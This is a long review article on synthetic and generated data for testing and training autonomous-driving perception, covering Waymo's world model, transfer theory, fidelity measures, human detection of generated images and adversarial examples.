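Waymo presented its Waymo World Model on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that was pretrained on a very large and varied set of videos. NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes Genie 3 as running at 24 frames per second and staying consistent for minutes. Waymo then trained it further to generate lidar data as well as camera images, in the format its cars' sensors produce.

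Waymo (2026) describes three ways to control what its model generates. Engineers can specify the car's driving actions, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can change the layout, including the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also write a text prompt that changes the time of day and the weather, or describes a completely new scene. The model can also take an ordinary dashcam video and generate what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded there.

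The published examples include a tornado, a raging fire, a truck blocking the road the wrong way round, and a car with furniture balanced on its roof. Others show a lion, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume and a tumbleweed the size of a car. Engineers choose the rare event in these examples, so the model can only add situations that they think to request. The announcement does not explain how the generated scenes are labelled. The position of a vehicle placed through the layout is known in advance, but if an elephant is requested in text, a person or program still has to find it in the images and lidar data.

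Waymo claims that the model stays realistic when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, whereas 3D Gaussian reconstructions break down because the cameras never captured the new view. This is plausible, since a generative model can invent what is missing. But an invented side street may differ from the real one, in which case the simulation no longer tests the car in that exact place. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, criticise diffusion models, which they say may hallucinate structures and struggle to keep the geometry consistent.

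There is little public evidence for these claims. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement. The videos show that the model can produce convincing examples, but not how often it fails. For ordinary streets, Waymo could measure the failure rate by generating lidar data from a recorded camera video and comparing them with the lidar data recorded on the same drive. For a tornado, there may be no recording to compare with, so the model is hardest to check for the rare events that make it attractive.

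A simulated flood can look realistic even if its physics is wrong. One of Waymo's videos shows a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. If the simulated car drives on, the model has to generate what happens next, which depends on the depth of the water. According to the keynote page, Genie 3 can model physical properties such as water, but Waymo's announcement does not address whether the Waymo version correctly predicts when a car will stall or float.

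The San Antonio flood came about ten weeks after that announcement, but blaming the simulation would be too simple. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese article about world models and roadworks, argues that situations covered in training can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs on the road to cause new failures. In San Antonio, the error was to keep driving along a fairly fast road. A test in a cul-de-sac, where cars drive slowly, might not have revealed that error even if the water had looked completely realistic.

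## Can a model tell synthetic data from natural data?

Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick claim that a model draws no distinction between natural and artificial data. This is true in the weak sense that a model neither receives nor reports a label of origin. Two stronger versions of the claim need experiments. One is that a network could not separate synthetic from natural images even if trained to do so. The other is that an ordinary driving model, without such training, behaves the same on both. Recent experiments count against both versions, although those on separating images used pictures of animals, and those on driving used small sets of ordinary street scenes.

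### When a low error on synthetic data carries over

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, study a classifier trained only on synthetic images and then used on natural ones. They assume covariate shift, meaning that an image has the same correct label in both collections and only the mix of images differs. Driving data can violate this assumption. For example, CornerSim and Cityscapes label rows of houses differently.

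Whether a low error carries over depends on the density ratio, which is the frequency of a kind of image in natural data divided by its frequency in synthetic data. If wet roads at night make up 2% of natural images and 0.5% of synthetic ones, the ratio is 4. Let p(x) and q(x) be the frequencies of image x in natural and synthetic data, and e(x) the probability that the classifier gets it wrong. If the ratio never exceeds a number C, then

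$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{natural}} = \int e(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx \;\le\; C\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\text{synthetic}}$$

With C = 4, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of synthetic images is wrong on at most 4% of natural ones. It reaches 4% only if all its errors fall on the images that the synthetic data under-represent most.

Odunlami and colleagues prove a related result for training on a limited number of images. If the ratio has an upper limit, the error bound falls at the same rate as with natural training data, apart from a constant factor. If the ratio has no upper limit but its average square is finite, the bound falls more slowly. Halving the part of the bound that more data can reduce takes 16 times as many images in the first case and 256 times as many in the second. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual training may do much better.

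The ratio is undefined for natural images that have no synthetic counterpart, because its denominator is zero. Suppose a generator cannot produce the glare of a low sun, which appears in 3% of natural images. If C is 4 for all other images and the synthetic error is 1%, the natural error can reach 4% + 3% = 7%. If the missing images are rare corner cases, the problem will hardly show in the overall error, as in the earlier example of a new class of road user.

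### Why the two collections may not overlap at all

In the extreme case, every synthetic image contains some trace that no camera leaves, so no image belongs to both collections, however similar they look. A classifier could use this trace to label every synthetic image correctly and every natural image incorrectly. Testing it on more synthetic images would not reveal the errors, since it behaves exactly like a perfect classifier on all of them. Odunlami and colleagues prove that such a classifier exists whenever the chosen type of network is flexible enough to approximate this behavior.

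Making synthetic images more similar to natural ones does not remove the problem. Researchers often measure the gap between two collections by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the images in one collection to turn it into the other. Suppose the pixel values add up to an even number in every natural image and an odd number in every synthetic image. Changing one pixel by one step would turn a natural image into a possible synthetic one, so the distance can be tiny, but the collections have no image in common.

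The geometry of some generators' outputs gives a reason to expect such a separation. A generative adversarial network turns a fairly short list of random numbers into an image with far more pixel values, so its possible outputs resemble a thin sheet inside the space of all images. A natural image will almost certainly lie off that sheet. Odunlami and colleagues consider the situation less clear for diffusion models, which may give every image at least some probability.

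They recover a guarantee by limiting how abruptly the classifier's score can change. Suppose a correctly classified synthetic image has a score of 2, the answer switches at a score of 0, and the score can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance between images. The answer then stays the same for every image within a distance of 4. If the right label also stays the same over that distance, the classifier is right about all natural images within it. Its error on natural images can exceed the lowest achievable error by at most the share of natural images that lie outside the guaranteed distance of every correctly classified synthetic image. In practice, ordinary networks can switch their answer within a very short distance, as adversarial examples demonstrate, so the guaranteed distance may be too small to cover many natural images.

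The content of the synthetic data also matters. In an experiment with points on a plane, Odunlami and colleagues began with identical natural and synthetic collections and gradually moved the synthetic one away. Moving it across the boundary between the two classes removed one class from the training data, and the error jumped to the level of guessing. Close to that jump, some training runs still reached the lowest possible error while others did no better than chance. When they moved the collection along the boundary, so that both classes remained, the typical model still did much better than guessing after the collections had separated completely. By analogy, synthetic night scenes with and without pedestrians might teach a model something useful even if the darkness looks wrong, but scenes without any pedestrians could not.

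### Generated big cats and bears

To test how far this theory applies to current generators, Odunlami and colleagues took 10,400 photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A model that processes images and text wrote a caption for each photograph, and four image generators used the captions as prompts. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each made a counterpart for every photograph. HunyuanImage 3.0 made only 1,000 because it needed so much computing time, so there were 32,200 generated images in total.

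The researchers then trained a network to tell the photographs from the generated images. They used a network pretrained without ImageNet, so it could not simply recognise the photographs. They measured accuracy separately for each kind of animal and averaged the results. They describe the accuracy as "almost perfect", though not 100%, and show the values in a chart but not in the text.

This result shows that a network can tell synthetic images from natural ones, at least for these animals and generators, but not which differences it used. It could have relied on anything that consistently differs between the collections, including compression, sharpness or the way photographers frame an animal. High accuracy therefore does not prove that the generators draw leopards badly. It also does not prove that the collections have no overlap, since that would require perfectly separating all possible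 images, not just a sample.

A second experiment tested whether the worst case exists. The researchers trained classifiers on generated images with correct labels and photographs with inverted labels. One of these classifiers was wrong on at most 0.5% of the synthetic images and on 99.25% of the natural ones. Anyone who tested it only on synthetic images would have rated it excellent. No classifier could fit both sets of labels if the two collections overlapped substantially, because similar images would then have conflicting labels. Developers would almost certainly never produce such a classifier by accident, because it was trained on deliberately mislabelled photographs.

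Ordinary training gave a more encouraging result. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks with different architectures on synthetic images alone and tested them on both synthetic and natural images. For each generator, networks with a lower synthetic error tended to have a lower natural error. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation between networks (r² = 0.92). A developer could therefore use synthetic images to choose between candidate models with some confidence. The correlation alone does not show how large the natural error is, because natural errors could be three times as high as the synthetic ones and still fit a straight line equally well.

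Odunlami and colleagues cannot attribute this good behaviour to overlap between the collections, since their other experiments suggest there is little. They attribute it instead to neural networks, which seem to learn rules that also work on natural images more readily than rules that depend on a trace. Why they do so is an open question, and the answer could differ for driving. Each picture in this experiment had one main animal and one label, whereas a perception model has to find many objects of different sizes and assign a class to every pixel.

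A network may be more likely to rely on the generator's trace when the training set mixes synthetic and natural data. If a developer adds 1,000 synthetic images of collapsed roads to natural recordings that contain none, the trace appears in every image of a collapsed road and in no other image. A network can then lower its training loss by detecting the trace, and might miss a collapsed road in front of a real camera. The developer can counter this by passing ordinary scenes through the same generator, so that the trace no longer predicts the hazard.

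### Four kinds of fidelity

The animal experiments compare whole collections, but developers testing a driving system often want to know whether one particular synthetic image is good enough. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines four kinds of fidelity for this purpose. Each compares the synthetic image with natural images that fit the same scenario description, such as "one car close ahead, one far away, rain".

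Let x be the synthetic image, x′ a natural image of the same scenario, h the perception model and h_l(x) the values that layer l of the network computes for x. D stands for a suitable measure of distance and ε for a limit that the tester sets. A synthetic image has input, output or latent-feature fidelity if at least one natural image meets the corresponding condition:

$$\text{input:}\quad D_{\text{in}}(x, x') \le \varepsilon_{\text{in}}$$

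$$\text{output:}\quad D_{\text{out}}(h(x), h(x')) \le \varepsilon_{\text{out}}$$

$$\text{latent feature:}\quad D(h_l(x), h_l(x')) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every chosen layer } l$$

Input fidelity concerns only the pixels, so it is the same for every model. Output and latent-feature fidelity depend on the model, so an image may be good enough for testing one detector but not another.

The fourth kind, safety-aware fidelity, ignores differences that do not matter for safety. Suppose a detector for automatic emergency braking finds both cars in the natural image but only the near one in the synthetic image. The outputs differ, but the synthetic image still has safety-aware fidelity if the far car poses no danger. If the detector misses the near car in both images, the synthetic image also passes, because it reproduces a dangerous error. If the detector misses the near car in the natural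 image but finds it in the synthetic one, the synthetic image fails, because testing on it would hide the error.

In practice, a tester has only a limited set of natural images for each scenario. Cheng and colleagues point out that this makes the measurement conservative, because adding images could provide a closer match but never remove one. However, a synthetic image has to match only "at least one" natural image, so the test can miss differences in failure rate. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one of 100 natural photographs of a scenario, and in every synthetic image of it. Each synthetic image matches that one photograph and passes, although the failure rate is 100 times higher in the simulation. The definitions also require a natural counterpart for each synthetic image, but not a synthetic counterpart for each natural failure.

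### Why photo-realistic is not real

Engineers sometimes remark that "photo-realistic is not real", and Cheng and colleagues use the definitions to make this precise. A photo-realistic image has input fidelity because its pixels are close to those of a natural image. This guarantees a similar output only if the model is locally robust, meaning that its output stays nearly the same for all images within a certain distance. Suppose the output is stable up to a distance of 2. A synthetic image at a distance of 1.5 from a photograph will produce nearly the same output as the photograph, but one at a distance of 3 may not, even if a person would notice neither difference. This resembles an adversarial example, except that nobody chose the difference to mislead the model.

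Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on 90 photographs from KITTI, the German driving dataset, after removing repetitive scenes by hand. They made three synthetic versions of each photograph, each with a different method. The first method restyled the photograph to look like an image from the CARLA simulator. The other two used ControlNet, an addition to a diffusion model that makes its images follow a given structure. One followed the photograph's edges and the other its estimated depths.

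They ran three standard object detectors on the photographs and their synthetic versions, and counted the large objects that a detector found in only one of the two images. They treated small objects as too distant to matter, which they acknowledge is a crude substitute for a safety analysis. They also tried different levels of contrast, brightness and sharpness. The table gives the number of disagreements over all 90 images for the best and worst settings.

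| Detector | Restyled to look like CARLA | Generated from edges | Generated from depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 to 123 | 216 to 231 | 230 to 240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 to 244 | 475 to 512 | 592 to 610 |
| SSD300 | 105 to 130 | 107 to 117 | 240 to 256 |

The detectors behaved differently on natural and synthetic images. Even the best combination produced more than one disagreement about a large object per image. The choice of method mattered more than the image settings in most comparisons, but its effect depended on the detector. Images generated from edges were about twice as inconsistent as restyled images for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but about equally consistent for SSD300. This supports the argument that fidelity depends on the model under test.

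These counts do not isolate the effect of an image being synthetic. A restyled photograph keeps much of the original, whereas an image generated from edges has new colours and textures throughout, so part of the difference comes from how much each method changes. It would also help to compare two real photographs of the same street taken a moment apart, because a detector's results sometimes differ between those too.

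At the best settings for the restyled images, ignoring small objects reduced Faster R-CNN's disagreements from 462 to 215, but FCOS's only from 112 to 105. A tester who demands full agreement in the output could therefore reject images because of cars that are too far away to matter, at least with some detectors.

Cheng and colleagues call the search for good settings calibration, by which they mean adjusting the generator while leaving the detector unchanged. Each of the three settings could take five values, which gives 125 combinations. For SSD300 on restyled images, the best combination had 105 disagreements and the worst had 130. The best of 125 combinations will look good partly by luck, and the researchers selected and scored the settings on the same 90 images. They leave testing on new images to later work.

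They also tried a less direct method, in which ChatGPT described a photograph and DALL-E 3 drew a new image from the description. Because they could not precisely control the number and positions of the vehicles, they could no longer compare the images object by object, so they compared how often a detector missed nearby objects overall. Any generator that takes only a text prompt would have the same problem.

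### The same output from different evidence

A model can also give the same output for different reasons. It might steer left in a photograph because of the lane edge, and steer left by the same amount in the synthetic version because of an odd streak in the sky. The two images then have output fidelity, but the agreement may disappear in a scene where the streak is elsewhere. Latent-feature fidelity may miss this because it compares all the values in a layer, including those that hardly affect the output.

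*Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) proposed decisive-feature fidelity, which compares the parts of a photograph and its rendered counterpart that determine a model's output. The study used 2,126 pairs, each consisting of a KITTI photograph and the matching frame from Virtual KITTI 2, a rendered dataset that follows the same camera path. In one pair, adjusting a generator to match a model's output reduced the disagreement in output by 74% but increased the difference between the parts that determined it by 16%. Outputs can therefore become more similar while the evidence behind them becomes less so, though a single pair cannot show how common this is.

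Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) then built a more thorough benchmark in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. Their software finds the decisive parts of an image by changing pixels step by step until the model's output has shifted by a set amount, while keeping the total change small. The places where the pixels had to change most form a map of the evidence. The software reduces each map to a 16-by-16 grid and calculates the mean squared difference between the maps for the photograph and the synthetic image. A low value means that the model relied on similar parts of both.

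A variant uses a separate segmentation model to group the evidence by type of object, such as road, pole or sky. In the synthetic images, the driving models relied less on poles, traffic lights, vegetation and terrain. They seemed to rely more on sky, buildings and fences, but this increase was within statistical uncertainty.

The benchmark used 96 pairs from three Virtual KITTI scenes. Ten versions of a ControlNet generator each produced a synthetic image for every pair. Three driving models then processed all the images without further training. One predicted a steering angle, one marked the drivable area and one marked lane lines. This gave 96 × 10 × 3 = 2,880 comparisons.

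The outputs often differed considerably. With the baseline generator, the drivable areas in the synthetic image and the photograph had an average intersection over union of only 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this difference may come from imperfect matching between the photographs and the rendered scenes. Better-looking images did not always give better agreement. One generator produced visibly broken pictures, with about three times the baseline's average pixel error, yet its drivable-area score was 0.58.

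The researchers then looked for comparisons that ranked high for similarity in appearance and output but also high for differences in evidence. They found 426, or 14.8% of the total, with 163 for steering, 116 for the drivable area and 147 for lane lines. If outward similarity and evidence were unrelated, about 389 comparisons (13.5%) would have met the rule by chance. The excess of 37 is statistically significant but small. More importantly, the count is far from zero, whereas it would be close to zero if images that looked right and gave the right output also led the model to use the same evidence.

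The rule uses ranks within the benchmark, so the 426 comparisons are not all close matches in absolute terms. The average lane-line agreement was only 0.12 on a scale up to 1, and the paper's example of a good match scored 0.20. "Appearance" here means similarity to the rendered Virtual KITTI frame that the generator was meant to imitate, not to the photograph. The 14.8% is therefore not an estimate of how many simulated tests give the right answer for the wrong reason.

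Correlations support a similar conclusion without such a cut-off. If outputs that agreed well also relied on similar evidence, output agreement and evidence distance would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.14 for the drivable area, −0.09 for lane lines and +0.22 for steering, where pairs with better agreement tended to differ slightly more in evidence. On 60 further pairs from two scenes absent from the generators' training data, all three correlations were close to zero. Distances between the models' internal features also predicted the difference in evidence poorly.

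### Does the measure detect a real difference?

A weak correlation could also mean that the evidence map is mostly noise. Safaei and colleagues checked this by training two copies of the steering model on images with a small added patch. For one copy, the patch's brightness indicated the correct steering angle and the road did not. For the other, the reverse was true. They then set the patch in 60 new frames so that both copies agreed equally well with the original model.

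The patch-dependent copy could be identified from the maps but not from the outputs. Its map concentrated on the patch 3.5 times as strongly as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the other copy. Its evidence was also about twice as far from the original model's as the other copy's was. These results are good evidence that the measure works for steering, but a similar test for the drivable-area and lane-line models did not succeed.

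Other checks were less favourable. When the researchers replaced all the steering model's learned values with random ones, its map still had a correlation of 0.56 with the original, so part of the map must reflect the image and not what the model had learned. They also calculated the evidence with a second method, based on how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The results of the two methods correlated strongly for the drivable area (0.87), but hardly at all for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). With both methods, there was little connection between output agreement and evidence, but the images with the largest differences were often not the same. Safaei and colleagues therefore advise against using the measure to rank individual generators.

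### A failed attempt at calibration

If developers can measure a difference in evidence, they might be able to train a generator to reduce it. *Quantifying Fidelity* reported some success using a small network to adjust the generator's settings for each scene. The difference in evidence fell for all three models on 425 held-out pairs. The reduction was 0.064 for steering but only 0.008 for lane lines, which is small compared with 0.582, the value below which 90% of the calibration pairs lay. Agreement in output also improved.

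Safaei and colleagues did not reproduce this gain in the later benchmark. They compared the baseline generator with nine versions trained to match the driving models' outputs, their evidence or both. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant improvement in evidence for any driving model. The three versions trained to match the steering model also produced poor images. In a separate sample, an automatic check flagged all 36 of their images as failures.

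Such calibration may still be possible despite the failure. The successful experiment adjusted a few settings, while the later one retrained the whole ControlNet and tested the result differently, so Safaei and colleagues cannot tell which change was responsible. With only 96 pairs, they could also have missed a modest improvement. But the first result now supports the idea less than it seemed to, especially since the same research group obtained both.

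The benchmark also covers only single camera images from one pair of related datasets, without lidar, video or a complete driving system. The researchers drew the 96 pairs at random from ordinary drives, so the results do not show whether a flooded road or a fallen tree would produce larger differences. The method may not work for such cases, because it needs a matching natural photograph for each synthetic image, and there may be none.

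Safaei and colleagues suggest using the measure only to find problems. If the driving model gives the expected output for a synthetic scene but bases it on different evidence than in the matching photograph, a person should review the scene before anyone relies on the test. Similar evidence removes one reason for doubt, but it does not establish that the driving model is safe or that the simulation is accurate in other ways. The check takes about one second per image and model on a single graphics card, so developers could run it on large test sets wherever they have matching photographs.

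## Can people tell, and do they notice the same differences as a model?

People usually do better than guessing when they try to tell natural from synthetic data by eye, but they make many mistakes, and the differences they notice are often not the ones that change a model's output. Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick write that people always tell the two apart, which recent experiments contradict, and expect the task to become harder as generators improve.

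### Photographs and generated images

For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues put 149 photographs and 450 generated images of people on a public website and asked visitors which were which. In the main phase, 37,568 participants correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the photographs, where guessing would give 50%. These averages exclude images that more than 90% of participants got right, so accuracy on the full set was somewhat higher. Of the participants who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing.

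After each visitor's first five images, the website varied the viewing time at random. Accuracy on generated images rose from 72% after one second to 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after 20. After one second, 43% of the generated images fooled more than half of their viewers, and after 20 seconds 17% still did. Extra time helped most with objects that could not work as drawn, such as a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Accuracy on photographs stopped improving after about five seconds, probably because a photograph rarely contains anything that proves it is real.

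Other experiments gave very different results. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people averaged 85.2% accuracy on portraits. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people scored 54% on deliberately difficult images.

Much of this spread may come from how researchers choose the images. Kamali and colleagues selected their 450 images from more than 3,000, so they also generated 482 new images from 39 of the prompts without selecting the best. The hand-picked images were harder to detect than 84% of the new ones. Differences in selection also make it hard to check whether people are getting worse at this task. Kim and Kim found higher accuracy than Kamali and colleagues despite using newer generators, but the two studies used different images.

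There is little evidence on whether training helps people spot fake images. Pavão found limited improvement when people repeated the test. Visitors to Kamali and colleagues' website at first called 63% of images fake, and this bias towards answering "fake" shrank after a few images. Neither experiment compared people who had been taught what to look for with people who had not.

Video can be harder. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of about 8 to 12 seconds, half of them real. Participants could replay each clip as often as they liked, but they classified only 60% of the clips correctly.

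| Type of clip | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Real footage | 64% |
| Generated from a still image | 79% |
| Real footage extended beyond its original frame | 49% |
| Generated from text | 43% |

Viewers therefore mistook clips generated from text for real footage more than half the time. But each method used a different video model and contributed only six clips, so the table does not show which method is most convincing in general.

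Sarfraz and colleagues report that participants were generally biased towards assuming clips were synthetic. Their averages do not support this, since they imply that participants answered "AI-generated" slightly less than half the time. The bias does appear for real footage of natural scenery, which participants called AI-generated about 52% of the time.

### Ratings of driving scenes

Nobody seems to have published a comparable real-or-fake test on driving scenes. Researchers in this field usually ask people to rate realism or choose the better of two images.

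The closest study is *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which used an image-editing model to insert rare objects, such as a deer or a fallen tree, into 29 driving scenes. Five people rated the realism of 250 of these images and 75 natural corner cases from 1 to 5, without knowing which were which. The synthetic images averaged 4.31 and the natural ones 4.58, a larger difference than chance would explain. Tang and colleagues do not claim that the two sets look equally real. They had also discarded failed edits and put the rest through six rounds of human review, so the ratings reflect that review as well as the quality of the model's edits.

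Such averages cannot be converted into a detection rate. If every synthetic image scored 4 and every natural one 5, a rater could tell them all apart. If scores in both groups ranged from 2 to 5, the same difference in averages would barely help a rater classify any single image.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) reports how natural people and models rated simulated and real lane images. One hundred people gave the simulated images an average of 3.89 and the real ones 3.98. Driving models that process images and text gave them 4.23 and 4.32. Both groups rated the real images 0.09 higher on average, but they may have given low ratings to different images. A model's ratings also don't show whether it would find the same lane in a simulated image and a real one.

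Many studies do not ask people to compare synthetic images with natural ones. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), 22 non-experts chose between two versions of synthetic fog on each of 20 photographs, so the version they preferred could still look unlike real fog. *WorldLens* (2025) has annotators judge whether generated videos look like real recordings, using criteria such as perspective, flicker and lighting. It describes high-scoring scenes as "perceptually indistinguishable from real-world videos", but showing this would require testing whether people can tell the generated videos from real recordings.

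People can also judge movement separately from appearance. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), 44 people with backgrounds in transport rated how realistically vehicles and pedestrians behaved in videos. Four videos with generated behaviour scored between 3.96 and 4.08 out of 5, close to the scores for videos based on recorded movements. This result is useful because Kowol identified unnatural movement as one of the main weaknesses of simulated data. The ratings do not show whether a camera model would detect the simulated pedestrians as reliably as real ones.

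### Do small adversarial changes affect people?

The pixel changes that mislead a model can also influence people, but much less. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found this effect when people saw images only briefly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested people without a time limit.

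Participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for instance of an omelette. One was altered to make a network classify it as a cat, and the other to make the network classify it as a truck. Participants had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Someone unaffected by the changes would choose the version altered toward the named object 50% of the time.

When no pixel value changed by more than two steps on a scale from 0 to 255, participants chose the expected image in 52% of trials. A neural network not used to create the changes chose it in 85.3%. The network's rate was therefore about 18 times as far from chance as the participants' rate. Across all sizes of change tested in this experiment, up to 16 steps, the participants' bias was about 5 to 7 percentage points.

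Participants made few errors, even at 16 steps, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify a single altered image. These figures therefore do not mean that 2% of people mistake an omelette for a cat. The effect appears only when the answer choices leave out what the image obviously shows. A person would almost certainly still recognise a stop sign with such changes.

Earlier work suggested closer agreement between people and models. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), which included a test with distorted handwritten digits, 89% of the 200 participants in that test identified the computer's wrong answers more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. People may have been making educated guesses from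 features such as colour. For example, a yellow and black pattern might suggest "school bus" to someone who does not see a bus in it. This objection is weaker for the omelette experiment, because both versions show the same object and participants' choices changed with the question.

Training a model to withstand small pixel changes does not make it classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four models trained this way and generated 1,008 images on which two of them strongly disagreed. For example, one model classified an image as a garbage truck and the other classified it as a lion. Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each model matched their choices about half the time, whereas the majority choice of other participants did so about 85% of the time.

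The 50% figure is partly a result of the experiment's design. The two models gave opposite answers, so every human choice had to agree with exactly one of them, and the average over all four models had to be about 50%. One model could still have agreed with people much more than the others did, but none stood out. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that Reznik and colleagues had not used to create the images. These agreed with participants on 67.3% of choices, while participants agreed with each other on 81.3%. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary photographs, because the researchers designed these images to cause disagreement.

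Traffic signs show a similar difference. When Ma and colleagues asked 121 people about altered signs, 68% recognised a stop sign in an older attack pattern that included the word "STOP". The researchers concluded that people rely mainly on the text, but the models in their tests usually detected a stop sign even without the word.

### Four combinations

A person may or may not notice the difference between a photograph and an altered or synthetic version of it, and a model may or may not respond to the two differently.

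| | Model responds about the same | Model responds differently |
|---|---|---|
| Person notices | A crude rendering of a street has flat colours and no shadows, but the detector still finds every car | A conspicuous patch on a stop sign makes the model misread it |
| Person does not notice | A traffic cone edited into a photograph looks natural, and the detector finds it as it would a real one | A generated street looks like a photograph, but the detector misses a nearby car that it finds in the original |

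The crude rendering is an illustration, but in the benchmark by Safaei and colleagues, visibly broken images were closer to natural ones for a model than better-looking images were, at least when the model marked the drivable area.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that people can easily identify attacks that use conspicuous patches. A safety driver might therefore see that someone has tampered with a sign but still not know what the car will do.

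Tang and colleagues ran 13 models on the 75 natural corner cases and on 75 synthetic images from the same categories, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on both. This is indirect evidence that models respond in the same way to a real traffic cone and an edited one. It does not establish this, because the rankings could match even if each model fails on different kinds of image in each set.

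Generated street scenes that mislead a model matter most for testing, because a reviewer cannot see anything wrong in the image. Adversarial examples with tiny pixel changes are the clearest case. The synthetic street scenes that Cheng and colleagues' detectors got wrong may be another, but the team did not test whether people could tell them from the photographs.

The cell that a pair of images falls into can also depend on how long a person looks and which model is tested. A person may overlook a badly drawn wheel after one second but notice it after 20, and one detector may miss a car that another finds. A better study would show the same pairs of driving images to people and several models, and count how many pairs fall into each cell.

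### What approval by eye can establish

People who label data can check whether a pedestrian is present, whether the bounding box fits, and whether an edit has removed a cyclist. The experiments with small perturbations suggest that labels usually remain correct after an image is perturbed, because people still recognise the main object. An image with a correct label may therefore still have been altered.

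Looking for synthetic images by eye would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images in a dataset are synthetic, and a reviewer is as accurate as the website visitors. The reviewer will flag 76 synthetic images and 2,574 natural ones, so only about 3% of the flagged images will be synthetic. A trained classifier may do better, as one did with pictures of animals in a study by Odunlami and colleagues.

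People are especially likely to mistake natural corner cases for generated images. Kamali and colleagues list unlikely situations, such as a selfie with a bear, among the signs that an image is generated. A reviewer who applies this rule to driving data might throw out a genuine recording of a bear in a residential street. Checking where the file came from would be safer than judging how plausible it looks.

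People can agree on what an image shows and still disagree about what the car should do. Tang and colleagues had three people independently list the acceptable actions for each image, such as slowing down or moving slightly to the left. All three gave identical lists for 78.5% of the images, but for only about 64% of those with road hazards such as potholes and oil spills. People can therefore disagree about the correct label for a synthetic scene even when it looks entirely convincing.

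People selecting synthetic scenes can remove floating animals, misplaced shadows and impossible road layouts. But if they keep only the best-looking images, they may discard crude ones that would have been useful to a model and keep attractive ones that it misreads. Reviewers who look at each image for one second will also miss faults that they would find in 20 seconds.

A person watching a simulator can judge whether the traffic moves believably and the rain looks wet, but these judgements don't establish that the perception model will make the same errors in the simulator as on the road. To test that, developers have to run the model on matching natural and synthetic scenes and compare its outputs. The comparison has to include scenes that reviewers rejected only because they looked artificial.

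## Does training on synthetic corner cases help with natural ones?

Synthetic data can improve a model's average performance on natural recordings, mostly when developers combine it with natural training data. It is much less clear whether synthetic corner cases help with natural ones, because very few experiments have tested this directly.

### Three training designs

Developers can train a model on synthetic data alone, pretrain it on synthetic data and then fine-tune it on natural data, or train it on a mixture. The first approach tests whether synthetic data can replace recordings, and the second tests whether it gives the model a useful start. In a mixture, synthetic samples can replace some of the recordings, which shows how much recording and labelling a developer could save, or they can be added to the full set of recordings, which shows whether they contribute something the recordings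 lack.

Every design needs a baseline, which is the same model trained on natural data for the same length of time, because models usually improve with longer training even without new data. If a developer trains a detector for 24 epochs (passes through the training set) on synthetic images and then for 24 on natural ones, a detector that had only the 24 natural epochs would be an unfair comparison, because it had half the training. In a mixture, added samples make each epoch longer, so adding 2,000 synthetic samples to 8,000 natural ones gives 25% more training steps per epoch. The same problem arises with synthetic data alone if the synthetic dataset is much larger than the natural one.

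Unequal training time can reverse the result of a comparison between detectors trained with and without synthetic data. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work for comparing models pretrained on synthetic data with baselines trained for half as many epochs. In their nuScenes example, a detector trained on 28,130 natural samples for the usual time reached a mean average precision of 34.5%. Two earlier methods that added generated video, Panacea and SubjectDrive, reached 37.1% and 38.1%, but with twice the training. When the natural-only detector was also trained for twice as long, it reached 38.4%, higher than both.

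### Synthetic data alone

*RealDriveSim* (Jadon, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained one type of object detector separately on four rendered datasets and tested it on natural images from Cityscapes. Mean average precision was 9.9% with VIPER, 14.9% with SHIFT, 44.1% with Synscapes and 48.6% with the paper's own dataset, also called RealDriveSim. The detector trained on VIPER scored zero for riders, trains and bicycles. It averaged only about 16% over the other five classes, so the zeros explain only part of its low score.

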